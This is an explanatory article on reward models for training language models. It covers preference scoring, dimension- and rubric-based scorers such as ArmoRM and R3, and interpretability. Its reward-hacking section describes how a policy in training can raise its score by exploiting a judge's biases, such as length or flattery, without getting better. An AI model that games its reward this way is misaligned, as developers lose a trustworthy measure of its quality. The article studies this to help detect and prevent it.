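# Reward models that score by rubric or by dimension: interpretability, controllability and resistance to gaming

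## What is a reward model, and what does scoring by rubric or by dimension add?

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train language models on tasks where no automatic check can tell whether an answer is right, such as giving advice or summarising a report. Most reward models return only one number. Some score separate qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, or check the answer against a written list of requirements, and then combine the results. Their designers hope that these separate results will show why an answer got its score and give developers something to adjust, and that a score people can inspect will be harder to cheat.

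### The training loop

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

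The language model in training goes by the name of the policy. In each round the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A frozen copy of the policy from before this training, the reference model, also takes part. The optimiser compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same text and charges the policy for drifting away. Training therefore maximises

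$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

A reward model is also useful without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers to one prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, but the reward model's scores determine which answer the user sees, so its faults can still affect the result.

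A human comparison records only which answer won. To learn from it, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) \;=\; \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt. During training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the person made, which is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The optimiser adjusts the reward model to make these losses small across the whole dataset.

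*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt from the policy and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training on these adjusted scores makes answers above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

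In both formulas, a fault that raises the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount cancels out, so only faults that change the differences between those scores do harm. The best known of these is a preference for long answers.

### What one number hides

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward a policy gains in training comes from writing longer answers. They grouped answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compared rewards within each band, where length could explain little of any difference. On WebGPT, a dataset of long-form answers with human preferences, average length grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the reward gain remained when they compared answers of similar length. That figure is rough because few answers from before and after training fell into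 the same band. In a run with a stronger penalty on drift from the starting model, 15% remained. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, just over half of the gain remained, so length explained less of it there.

They then dropped the learned reward model and rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the policy was trained with the learned reward model. The annotators were language models and may favour length, so the small gap is weaker evidence against the learned reward model than it seems. Still, a reward model that captured much about answer quality should have won by more.

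Developers have since curated their training data against this preference for longer answers, with mixed results. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, wrote three answers to each of a set of grade-school maths problems: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and the correct one padded to 477. If length did not affect a reward model's scores, it would rank the short and padded correct answers above the incorrect one equally often. None of the five models they tested did. An older model ranked the short correct answer above the incorrect one no more often than chance, but usually ranked the padded one above it. Several newer models penalised padding so much that they ranked some short incorrect answers above long correct ones.

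Neither fault is visible in these models' output, because a score of 2.3 could reflect either accuracy or length. The researchers found the two opposite faults only by constructing answers to test for them. More generally, Lambert writes that modelling preferences "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function".

### Two ways of opening the score

One remedy is to score by dimension. A dimension is a general quality, such as helpfulness, safety or verbosity, that the reward model scores on every output whatever the prompt. A dimension-decomposed scorer produces one number per dimension and then combines them. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a scorer of this kind, ArmoRM, and illustrates the benefit with a hypothetical example. If 40% of a high score comes from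 helpfulness and 60% from length, a developer can see that length counts for too much and adjust the scorer so that the whole score comes from helpfulness.

Suppose someone asks how to clear a blocked drain with household chemicals. Answer A gives full instructions but doesn't warn against mixing bleach with acid. Answer B is less detailed but includes the warning. On a five-point scale, A gets 5 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, while B gets 3 for helpfulness and 5 for safety.

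| Weights | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 | A |
| Helpfulness 0.3, safety 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.4 | B |

The part-scores are the same in both rows. The rule that turns several scores into one, known as the aggregation, decides which answer wins.

The other remedy is to score by rubric, which is a list of written criteria for judging an answer. Dimensions stay the same for every prompt, but developers often write or generate a new rubric for each one. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request that a museum curator might make, for five obscure artifacts to include in an exhibition about ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria include naming exactly five artifacts, taking each from a different culture and period, and avoiding irrelevant detail. The first two of these are tagged "Hard Rule" and the last is tagged "Principle" to mark their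 priority. Other rubrics use numerical weights for the same purpose.

A rubric does not score anything until something applies it. That is the work of a judge, a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to grade text; some papers call it a verifier. The judge returns a verdict on each criterion, often just 1 for satisfied and 0 for not satisfied. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, gives the simplest way of combining the verdicts, a weighted average:

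$$S(x,y) \;=\; \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. Suppose the three museum criteria have weights of 3, 3 and 1. An answer that lists five artifacts without padding, but takes two of them from Egypt, satisfies the first and the last and scores (3 + 0 + 1) / 7, or about 0.57. The missing 0.43 has an address: the criterion on different cultures.

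A judge can work without a rubric, on a general instruction to pick the better answer, in which case its standards stay implicit in the model. A judge with a rubric gives one overall score if the rubric is holistic, or a score on each criterion if it is analytic. Reasoning reward models write out an assessment, sometimes including their own rubric, before giving a score or a preference.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

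People call all of these systems interpretable, and the word covers three different claims.

The weakest is that the system shows its parts, so a reader can look up the safety score or the verdict on the Egyptian artifacts. Even this can fail when the rubric is visible. In what *The Rules of the Game* calls implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric together with the answer and returns a single number, so a reader can see the criteria but not how much each one contributed.

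A stronger claim is that the parts produced the score. The degree to which stated reasons or part-scores do this is called faithfulness. In the drain example, the summing step is faithful by construction, and anyone can redo the arithmetic. A reasoning reward model offers no such guarantee. It may write that an answer lost marks for a factual error when it would have given the same score without the error. A judge's written reasons, called its rationale, come from the same model as the score, but that alone does not mean they caused it.

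The third claim is that each part measures what it is named for. A number labelled "helpfulness" may largely track length, and Wang and colleagues report that most of the dimensions in their own scorer correlated highly with verbosity. In their hypothetical example, a score is 40% helpfulness and 60% length. If the helpfulness part also rises with length, the true share of length is above 60%, and a developer who sets the length weight to zero removes only part of its influence. This mislabelling can occur even when the weighted sum accurately shows how the parts were combined.

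These claims need different tests. Anyone can check whether the parts are shown by reading the output. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as changing a stated reason or a part-score and seeing whether the total changes. Testing whether a part-score measures the quality it is named for requires varying one quality of an answer while holding the others fixed, as Fein and colleagues did with length.

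### Controllability

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, rightly list interpretability and controllability as separate reasons for using rubrics. Controllability is the degree to which changing a criterion or weight changes scores and trained behaviour as intended, without changing much else. A predictable change in scores does not guarantee the intended change in behaviour. In the drain example, swapping the two weights reverses the ranking by arithmetic, but only testing can establish whether a policy trained on the new weights would write safer answers, and what else it would start to do.

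Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that penalising one dimension of an answer can change others. They trained a small language model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty proportional to the answer's length from the reward, which amounts to putting a negative weight on one dimension. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused these side effects, which a test of length alone would have missed. Their explanation is that qualities such as length and confidence are correlated in the reward, so when the optimiser can no longer increase the reward through one, it uses another.

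### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining reward while the quality the reward stands for stays flat or falls. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple model of how it arises when a judge supplies the reward:

$$\text{judge's score} \;=\; \text{true quality} \;+\; \text{bias} \;+\; \text{noise}$$

The bias term covers everything the judge rewards other than quality, such as length or flattery of the user. The optimiser receives only the sum of the terms, so if a policy's average score rises from 0.60 to 0.80, the extra 0.20 may come from better answers, better exploitation of the judge, or both. Hacking occurs when training increasingly raises the score through the bias term.

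True quality is not directly observable on open-ended tasks, so researchers approximate it with a stronger reference judge. The policy trains on scores from a training judge, while the reference judge grades the same answers without influencing the training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three frontier models that must agree unanimously as its reference judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this setup to define reward hacking as a policy learning to cater to the training judge, which shows up as a widening gap between the two judges' scores on prompts unlike those in training. The gap's growth matters more than its size, because a training judge that is always too generous by the same amount produces a constant gap.

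The gap between the two judges' scores is an imperfect measure of exploitation. It can widen while the reference judge's score is still rising, only more slowly, in which case the policy is improving and exploiting the training judge at the same time. It can also stay narrow if the policy exploits a weakness that both judges share.

### Evidence from evaluation

Much of what researchers know about judges comes from evaluation, where a judge grades answers and nobody trains a model on the grades. That evidence bears on reward because the procedure is essentially the same. *The Rules of the Game* points out that item-by-item scoring serves as a scoring function in evaluation and as part of the objective in training. A judge that misreads a criterion when grading a benchmark will also misread it when assigning reward, and the optimiser will then favour answers that are scored too highly because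 of the mistake.

A clean evaluation result is weak evidence that a reward model will hold up in training, because evaluation uses a fixed collection of answers, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones and moves towards those that score well. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can show whether an attempt to remove a bias from a reward model succeeded, moved the bias to another quality, or overshot and made the reward worse, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. They also reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases and found none that reported the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. Getting that evidence requires optimising against the altered reward, by training a policy or by best-of-N sampling, and then measuring the resulting answers, including on qualities that nobody meant to change.

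## How does a scorer with separate dimensions turn several scores into one?

A scorer with separate dimensions must score each one and decide how much weight each score gets when combining them. ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues released in 2024, learns the scores from ratings and the weighting rule from comparisons. Most other designs simplify one of these steps.

### From ratings to nineteen scores

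A comparison records only which answer won, so a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gives the same result as a pair rated 2 and 3. ArmoRM therefore learns from the ratings themselves.

Two datasets supply ten of its 19 dimensions. For HelpSteer, about 200 annotators in the United States rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated answers for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave an overall score. Five more datasets supply the other nine dimensions: five qualities of code, a true-or-false safety label and three further general scores. The scales differ, so Wang and colleagues converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1. No answer has all 19 ratings, and training ignores the missing ones.

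ArmoRM keeps dimensions with similar names separate because the raters and their instructions differed, so it has two outputs called helpfulness, one fitted to people's ratings and one to GPT-4's. This is more honest than merging them, but a reader can't tell from the label alone whose idea of helpfulness the number reflects. A few outputs, such as UltraFeedback's overall score, don't measure a specific quality. If one of those dominates the final score, the breakdown explains very little.

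To predict the ratings, Wang and colleagues started from an existing reward model, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and trained on comparisons in the usual way. When this model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it ends with a list of 4,096 numbers at the last token, known as its hidden state, $f(x,y)$. They froze the model and fitted a linear layer on top, so that each dimension's score is a weighted sum of those 4,096 numbers. The weights $W$ are the ones that minimise the squared error against the ratings $r$:

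$$\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, W^{\top} f(x,y) - r \,\big\rVert^2$$

This is ordinary linear regression, and it ran on a CPU. All 19 scores are therefore computed from one hidden state, which the model originally learned in order to predict a single preference, rather than from 19 separate assessments of the answer. Testing is needed to determine whether the scores measure distinct qualities, because having different names doesn't show that they do.

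### Taking out verbosity

The next step in ArmoRM combines the dimensions with weights that can't be negative, so no choice of weights could cancel out the correlation that most of them have with verbosity. Wang and colleagues instead subtract some of the verbosity score from each dimension before combining them:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \operatorname{Corr}(r'_i,\, r_{\text{verbosity}}) = 0$$

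With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, $\lambda_i$ is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the verbosity score. ArmoRM uses Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings rather than values. With either correlation, a dimension that closely tracks verbosity gets a large $\lambda_i$ and a large reduction in its score, while an unrelated dimension's score barely changes.

The correction was computed on the answers in UltraFeedback and holds on average over them, but some correlation can return on a different mix of prompts. It removes the correlation with the predicted verbosity rating, which is not quite the same as the number of words.

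### Weights that depend on the prompt

The simplest way to combine the corrected scores would be a fixed set of weights. Wang and colleagues considered that too rigid: safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and for little when a student asks for help with algebra. ArmoRM therefore has a gating network, or gate, a small neural network that computes a set of weights from the prompt. Its input is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, $f(x)$, and its output is 19 weights $g_i(x)$ that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

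$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

Ratings can't teach the gate anything, because they contain no information about which quality should win when two conflict. Comparisons do. Wang and colleagues froze everything else and trained the gate on ten preference datasets with the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The scaling factor $\beta$ is also learned and starts at 100. The scores need scaling because averages of numbers between 0 and 1 tend to lie close together. With $\beta = 100$, a difference of 0.02 between two answers' scores becomes 2, and the predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer wins is 0.88.

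This example has only two weighted dimensions. The verbosity scores matter only in the last row, where $\lambda$ is 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Verbosity | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Score with helpfulness 0.8, safety 0.2** | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| **Score with helpfulness 0.2, safety 0.8** | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| **Score with helpfulness 0.8, safety 0.2, after the verbosity correction** | 0.44 | 0.47 |

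Without the correction, A scores higher whenever the weight on helpfulness is above 0.625. Both answers respond to the same prompt and so have the same weights, which means A's lead is exactly the sum of the weighted differences on each dimension. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, helpfulness adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to A's lead and safety subtracts 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so A leads by 0.14.

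With the correction, B wins on the same weights. Substituting the correction into the final score shows why:

$$R = \sum_i g_i\, r_i \;-\; \Big(\sum_i g_i \lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

The subtraction gives verbosity a coefficient, here −0.42, that is not in the gate's output. Someone who applied the gate's weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to the original scores would wrongly predict a win for A. The sample code in ArmoRM's model card, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, accounts for this by multiplying the gate's output by a matrix that holds the verbosity correction. The result is the coefficient that each original score receives.

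### What the benchmarks tested

The main evidence for ArmoRM was its score on the benchmark introduced in *RewardBench* (2024). Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and a reward model gets credit for scoring the chosen answer higher. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its frozen part and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Most of ArmoRM's gain over the Bradley–Terry model came from reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat (76.8 against 65.1), and it did slightly worse on ordinary chat.

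That was an impressive result in 2024, but it doesn't show that splitting the score caused the improvement, because no single-score model in the comparison had the same training. ArmoRM's added layers also learned from ratings on 19 dimensions and from ten preference datasets.

Later results suggest that the data matter more than the design. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes performance on RewardBench as close to saturation. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, in which most items have one good answer among four, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary single-score models, without ArmoRM's separate dimensions. They used the Bradley–Terry loss and put their effort into filtering 26 million comparisons. Their 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 scores 84.1 on RewardBench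 2, against 66.5 for ArmoRM, and averages 85.8 across seven benchmarks, against ArmoRM's 67.4.

The single-score model is still competitive. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that it averages 85.6 over three benchmarks, compared with 86.2 for a much larger judge built on a 27-billion-parameter language model.

RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, is directly relevant to the verbosity correction because it varies the style of answers separately from their content. ArmoRM picks the better answer 80.4% of the time when that answer has the more elaborate style, but only 55.8% of the time, not far above chance, when the worse answer does. It therefore remains quite sensitive to style despite the correction. The single-score model of Liu and colleagues picks the better answer 97.0% and 86.5% of the time in the same two cases. Better comparisons seem to have reduced this bias more than an explicit penalty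 did, although the two models also differ in other ways.

High accuracy on such benchmarks doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results across 113 reward models. But when they trained policies with 17 reward models, the correlation mostly disappeared. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some top-scoring ones gave poor results because they came from a different base model than the policy. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

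None of these benchmarks tests interpretability. If someone swapped the labels on ArmoRM's honesty and code-style outputs, its scores and leaderboard positions would stay the same, but its explanations would be false.

### The gate and the missing reward direction

The weights that the gate assigns to a prompt are easy to read but much harder to explain. The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about six million parameters, roughly eighty times as many as the linear layer whose scores it weighs. It was trained only to predict which answer would win, so if a high weight on coherence happened to predict the winners on dangerous prompts, training would favour that as readily as a high weight on safety. Wang and colleagues give dangerous prompts as a reason for having a gate, but they report only the trained gate's ranking accuracy, not whether its safety weight rises on such prompts.

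The gate also complicates any attempt to look inside the model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for doing this with reward models. In a single-score model the last step is

$$r = w^{\top} h + b$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state, $w$ is a fixed list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction: moving the hidden state along it changes the reward, and moving at right angles to it changes nothing. This "reward direction" is the same for every prompt, so a researcher can take what any layer of the network adds to the hidden state and measure how far it points towards higher reward.

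ArmoRM has 19 such directions, $w_1$ to $w_{19}$, one for each dimension. Putting the gate and the verbosity correction together gives the direction that matters for a particular prompt:

$$w(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(w_i - \lambda_i\, w_{\text{verbosity}}\big)$$

Because $g_i(x)$ changes with the prompt, $w(x)$ does too, so a change inside the network that raises the reward on one prompt may lower it on another. For analyses that need a single direction, Nadaf uses the plain average of the 19 directions and acknowledges that this is an approximation.

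Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, including agreement, verbosity and hedging, and compared them with each model's reward direction on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The closest match was 0.34 in an earlier single-score Skywork model and 0.08 in ArmoRM. Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward doesn't line up with any single concept. That may be right, but some of the gap between the two models could come from the approximation used for ArmoRM. The average direction counts all 19 dimensions equally and leaves out the verbosity correction, so ArmoRM may never use it on a real prompt.

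The same work also shows that an exact breakdown of a score can be a poor guide to what causes it. The reward of a single-score model splits exactly into contributions from each part of the network. Nadaf tested whether the parts with the largest contributions also had the largest effect on the score. For each pair of answers, Nadaf replaced the output of one part at a time with what that part had produced for the worse answer, and recorded how much the better answer's score changed. Ranking the parts by contribution and by effect gave different results, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the largest contribution came from the last layer, but the largest effect came from replacing part of the first, on which everything later depends. The test used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so the exact figures mean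 little.

### Simpler rules for combining scores

A designer who wants an aggregation that people can read can use fixed weights, as in a weighted sum of rubric verdicts, and let a regression choose them. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, did this a year before ArmoRM. They asked a language model to score each answer on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and whether it had enough detail, with a separate prompt for each feature, and added the answer's length as a fourteenth. They rescaled each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then fitted a logistic regression to human comparisons:

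$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_c \lambda_c\,(r_c(A) - r_c(B))}}$$

Here $r_c$ is an answer's score on feature $c$, and $\lambda_c$ is a fitted coefficient (unrelated to ArmoRM's $\lambda_i$). The aggregation consists of 14 of these coefficients, which are the same for every prompt. When GPT-3.5 scored the features, the largest coefficients on a dataset of assistant conversations were for helpfulness (0.246), enough detail (0.235) and factuality (0.187).

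In one example, two answers respond to the question of what a person can create with Java programming. One describes Java in a full sentence and the other is just "Robots". Multiplying each difference in feature scores by its coefficient gives the full sentence a lead of 0.17 for helpfulness, 0.23 for detail and 0.42 for factuality. Factuality has the smallest of the three coefficients but contributes most to the lead because the two answers differ most on it. Explaining a particular verdict therefore requires the score differences as well as the coefficients.

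A feature can be hard to interpret even when its coefficient is easy to read. When the open model Flan-T5 scored the features, "fail-to-consider-context" received the largest positive coefficient, 0.420, although its name suggests that it should count against an answer. In the worked examples that Go and colleagues print, which use GPT-3.5, the better answers also score higher on this feature. Either the scale runs opposite to the name or the models misinterpreted the question. The regression compensated in either case, but a reader who relied on the name would misunderstand what a high score means.

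The simple design performed well. Go and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and had Claude 2 compare the pick with a random answer from the same 16. Picks by the version with Flan-T5 features won 74% of the time, against 59% for picks by a conventional reward model built on Flan-T5 with the same data. On a second dataset, of questions from online forums, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference within the margin of error.

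When selecting from more candidate answers, the compositional models' scores also diverged later and less from those of a separate "gold" reward model than the conventional model's scores did. This is to be expected, since a model with so few adjustable parameters can't fit many accidental patterns in its training data. But the conventional model had at most 20,000 comparisons to learn from, which is very few for three billion parameters, and the advantage could well disappear with millions of comparisons.

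When people choose the features by hand, the score leaves out any quality they didn't think of. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a way to generate features automatically from the data. The generated features performed as well as the hand-made set with the same number of features, and better with more.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, put a useful question to the test: how much accuracy does a readable aggregation cost? They had ten judges, each with its own instructions for one quality, score 2,000 answers. They then trained two aggregations to predict an overall preference score from the ten results. One was a small neural network. The other was a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve $s_j$ for each judge and adds up the results:

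$$f(z_1,\dots,z_{10}) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j(z_j)$$

Unlike a single weight, a curve can represent truthfulness as mattering a great deal up to some point and little beyond it. Each of the ten curves can also be plotted and inspected. The additive model accounted for 57.5% of the variation in preference scores, almost as much as the opaque neural network, at 57.8%. A plain average of the judges' scores accounted for 49.8%. When the researchers distorted the judges' scales, for instance by making them too generous, the average performed much worse, while the learned aggregations stayed fairly stable.

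This doesn't prove that ArmoRM could do without its gate, because neither aggregation had the prompt as an input. The preferences were also synthetic. A language model produced them by playing one of 14 characters, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive, chosen at random for each answer. Predicting the average of all 14 raised the additive model's figure to 69.5%, so part of the apparent error was disagreement among the characters.

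The harmlessness judge ranked among the least important, which Sprejer and colleagues call concerning for safety-critical uses. However, they measure importance as one minus a p-value, which reflects how confident one can be that a judge has some effect, not how large the effect is. If few of the prompts raised safety issues, harmlessness would look unimportant even to people who care about it a great deal.

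### Features found inside the model

All of these designs start with named qualities and then score them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes SARM, a model that finds patterns in a language model's hidden states and then learns how much each one counts towards the reward. The patterns are named only after that.

The tool for finding the patterns is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a mixture of a few "features" from a very large collection, and then to rebuild the original from that mixture. A single number in a hidden state usually responds to many unrelated things. The hope is that a feature, because only a few are active at once, will respond to just one. SARM applies the encoder to the hidden state $h$ at the last token, halfway up the language model, discards the layers above,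 and computes

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad r = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, which leaves 192 of 65,536 features active in the larger version of SARM. Training the weights $w_i$ requires only ordinary comparisons, not ratings on separate dimensions. SARM also has no gate. It uses the same reward weights for every prompt, though it applies them to features instead of raw hidden states, and prompts differ only in which features they activate.

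On RewardBench 2, SARM scored 73.6, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM and 71.8 for a single-score model with more parameters. Newer single-score models score much higher, but they were trained on hundreds of times more comparisons. At this scale, at least, making the score decomposable did not reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, which raised scores for good answers to safety prompts and barely changed them elsewhere. They did not train a policy with the edited reward.

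The feature names are the least reliable part of this method. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages that activated each feature and asked it to describe what they had in common. GPT-4o labelled one feature "ethical considerations", yet one of the three passages printed for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The passages for a feature labelled "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about tourists in a bar and advice on living under aliases. These features may well be real patterns that help predict preferences, but a developer who raised the weight on "ethical considerations" might also reward polite closing lines.

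SARM's features contribute to its score by construction. Other researchers use sparse autoencoders as probes, without building them into the reward model, so they need separate evidence that the features affect the score. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features in an existing reward model and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean training data. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) starts from a reward signal and finds one feature that responds clearly to mathematical symbols and another that responds to evaluative language but also to common function words. It presents both as features a practitioner can inspect and doesn't claim that they cause good reasoning.

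## How does a reasoning reward model get from a rubric to a score?

A reasoning reward model generates its judgment as text, one token at a time, and the score or preference is usually the last few tokens. ArmoRM and similar designs instead compute the overall score with a formula.

### One judgment from start to finish

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of reasoning reward models and includes a sample judgment of two answers to a question on the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms. Answer B introduces the disease, explains seven symptoms and suggests seeing a healthcare provider. The model receives the question, both answers and instructions to write a weighted rubric, compare the answers against it and name a winner.

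The model first writes four criteria: accuracy (40%), comprehensiveness (30%), clarity (20%) and helpfulness (10%). Its stated reason for giving accuracy a high weight is that correct medical information is important. It then writes that some items on A's list, such as certain skin lesions and "vision loss", are not typical of the disease. Finally, it chooses B, which matches the dataset's label.

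The percentages look like the weights in a weighted sum, but nothing multiplies them by anything. RM-R1 never gives A or B a number for accuracy. It generates the whole judgment $j$ with probability

$$P(j \mid x, y_A, y_B) = \prod_t P(j_t \mid x, y_A, y_B, j_{<t})$$

where $j_t$ is the next token and $j_{<t}$ is everything written so far. The token that names the winner is one more factor in this product. It can depend on the assessment, which comes earlier in the text, but it can also depend on anything else in the input, such as which answer is longer or comes first. This is the main difference from a dimension-decomposed scorer: nothing guarantees that the overall result follows from the assessment above it. The model could favour B on all four criteria and still name A.

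A fluent judgment can also give wrong reasons. That objection to A is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. Another version of the model, which Chen and colleagues trained without worked examples, wrote an equally fluent judgment that picked A and praised its list as comprehensive and clearly organised.

### Grading one answer, comparing two, and yes-or-no checks

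RM-R1 always compares two answers. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, present a reward model that handles three kinds of judgment in one format:

$$(e, s) = f(t, i, a, r)$$

The model takes a task instruction $t$, an input $i$, one or more answers $a$ and a rubric $r$, and returns an explanation $e$ and a result $s$. When the model grades one answer, $s$ is a whole number, typically from 1 to 5. When it compares two, $s$ indicates which is better. In a yes-or-no check, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, $s$ is true or false.

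*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that verdicts on each criterion for two answers are enough to work out which answer the rubric prefers, but a preference between them doesn't show which criteria either one met.

Comparisons are also awkward to train on, because GRPO needs a number for every answer in a group. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets these numbers by having the policy write a reference answer to each prompt. A judge compares every sampled answer with the reference twice, once in each order, because judges often favour one position. An answer scores 1 for two wins, 0.5 for one and 0 for none. This works, but the scores are coarse. If every answer in a group beats the reference twice, all the rewards are equal and the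 policy learns nothing from that group.

The alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. It trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so a pairwise judge can supply the labels directly.

### R3: the rubric as an input

ArmoRM's 19 dimensions are fixed at training time, so adding another requires collecting ratings and fitting the model again. R3 takes any rubric the user supplies as input along with the answer, so the user can add a criterion by writing another sentence.

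To train it, Anugraha and colleagues started with over four million examples from 45 sources, covering chat, reasoning and classification, and picked a varied 20,000. Most had no rubric, so they used templates to produce rubrics for comparisons and yes-or-no checks, and had GPT-4.1 mini write the missing ones for single-answer grading. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then judged every example, producing a long reasoning trace, a score and a short explanation. The researchers discarded examples where this score didn't match the dataset's label, which left about 14,000. For a smaller set of 4,000, they also dropped any example that a small model got right in all five attempts without reasoning.

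R3 is trained to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's text. The loss is the negative log-probability of each token, whether it belongs to the reasoning, the explanation or the score.

The 14-billion-parameter R3 model built on Qwen3 scores 84.0 on RM-Bench, about the same as an RM-R1 model more than twice its size (83.9). Much of that score comes from the newer base model, which scores 81.5 before R3 training. When R3 and RM-R1 start from the same 14-billion-parameter model, R3 leads by 0.9 points on RM-Bench and trails by 0.8 on RewardBench, so they perform about equally, though R3 needed far less data.

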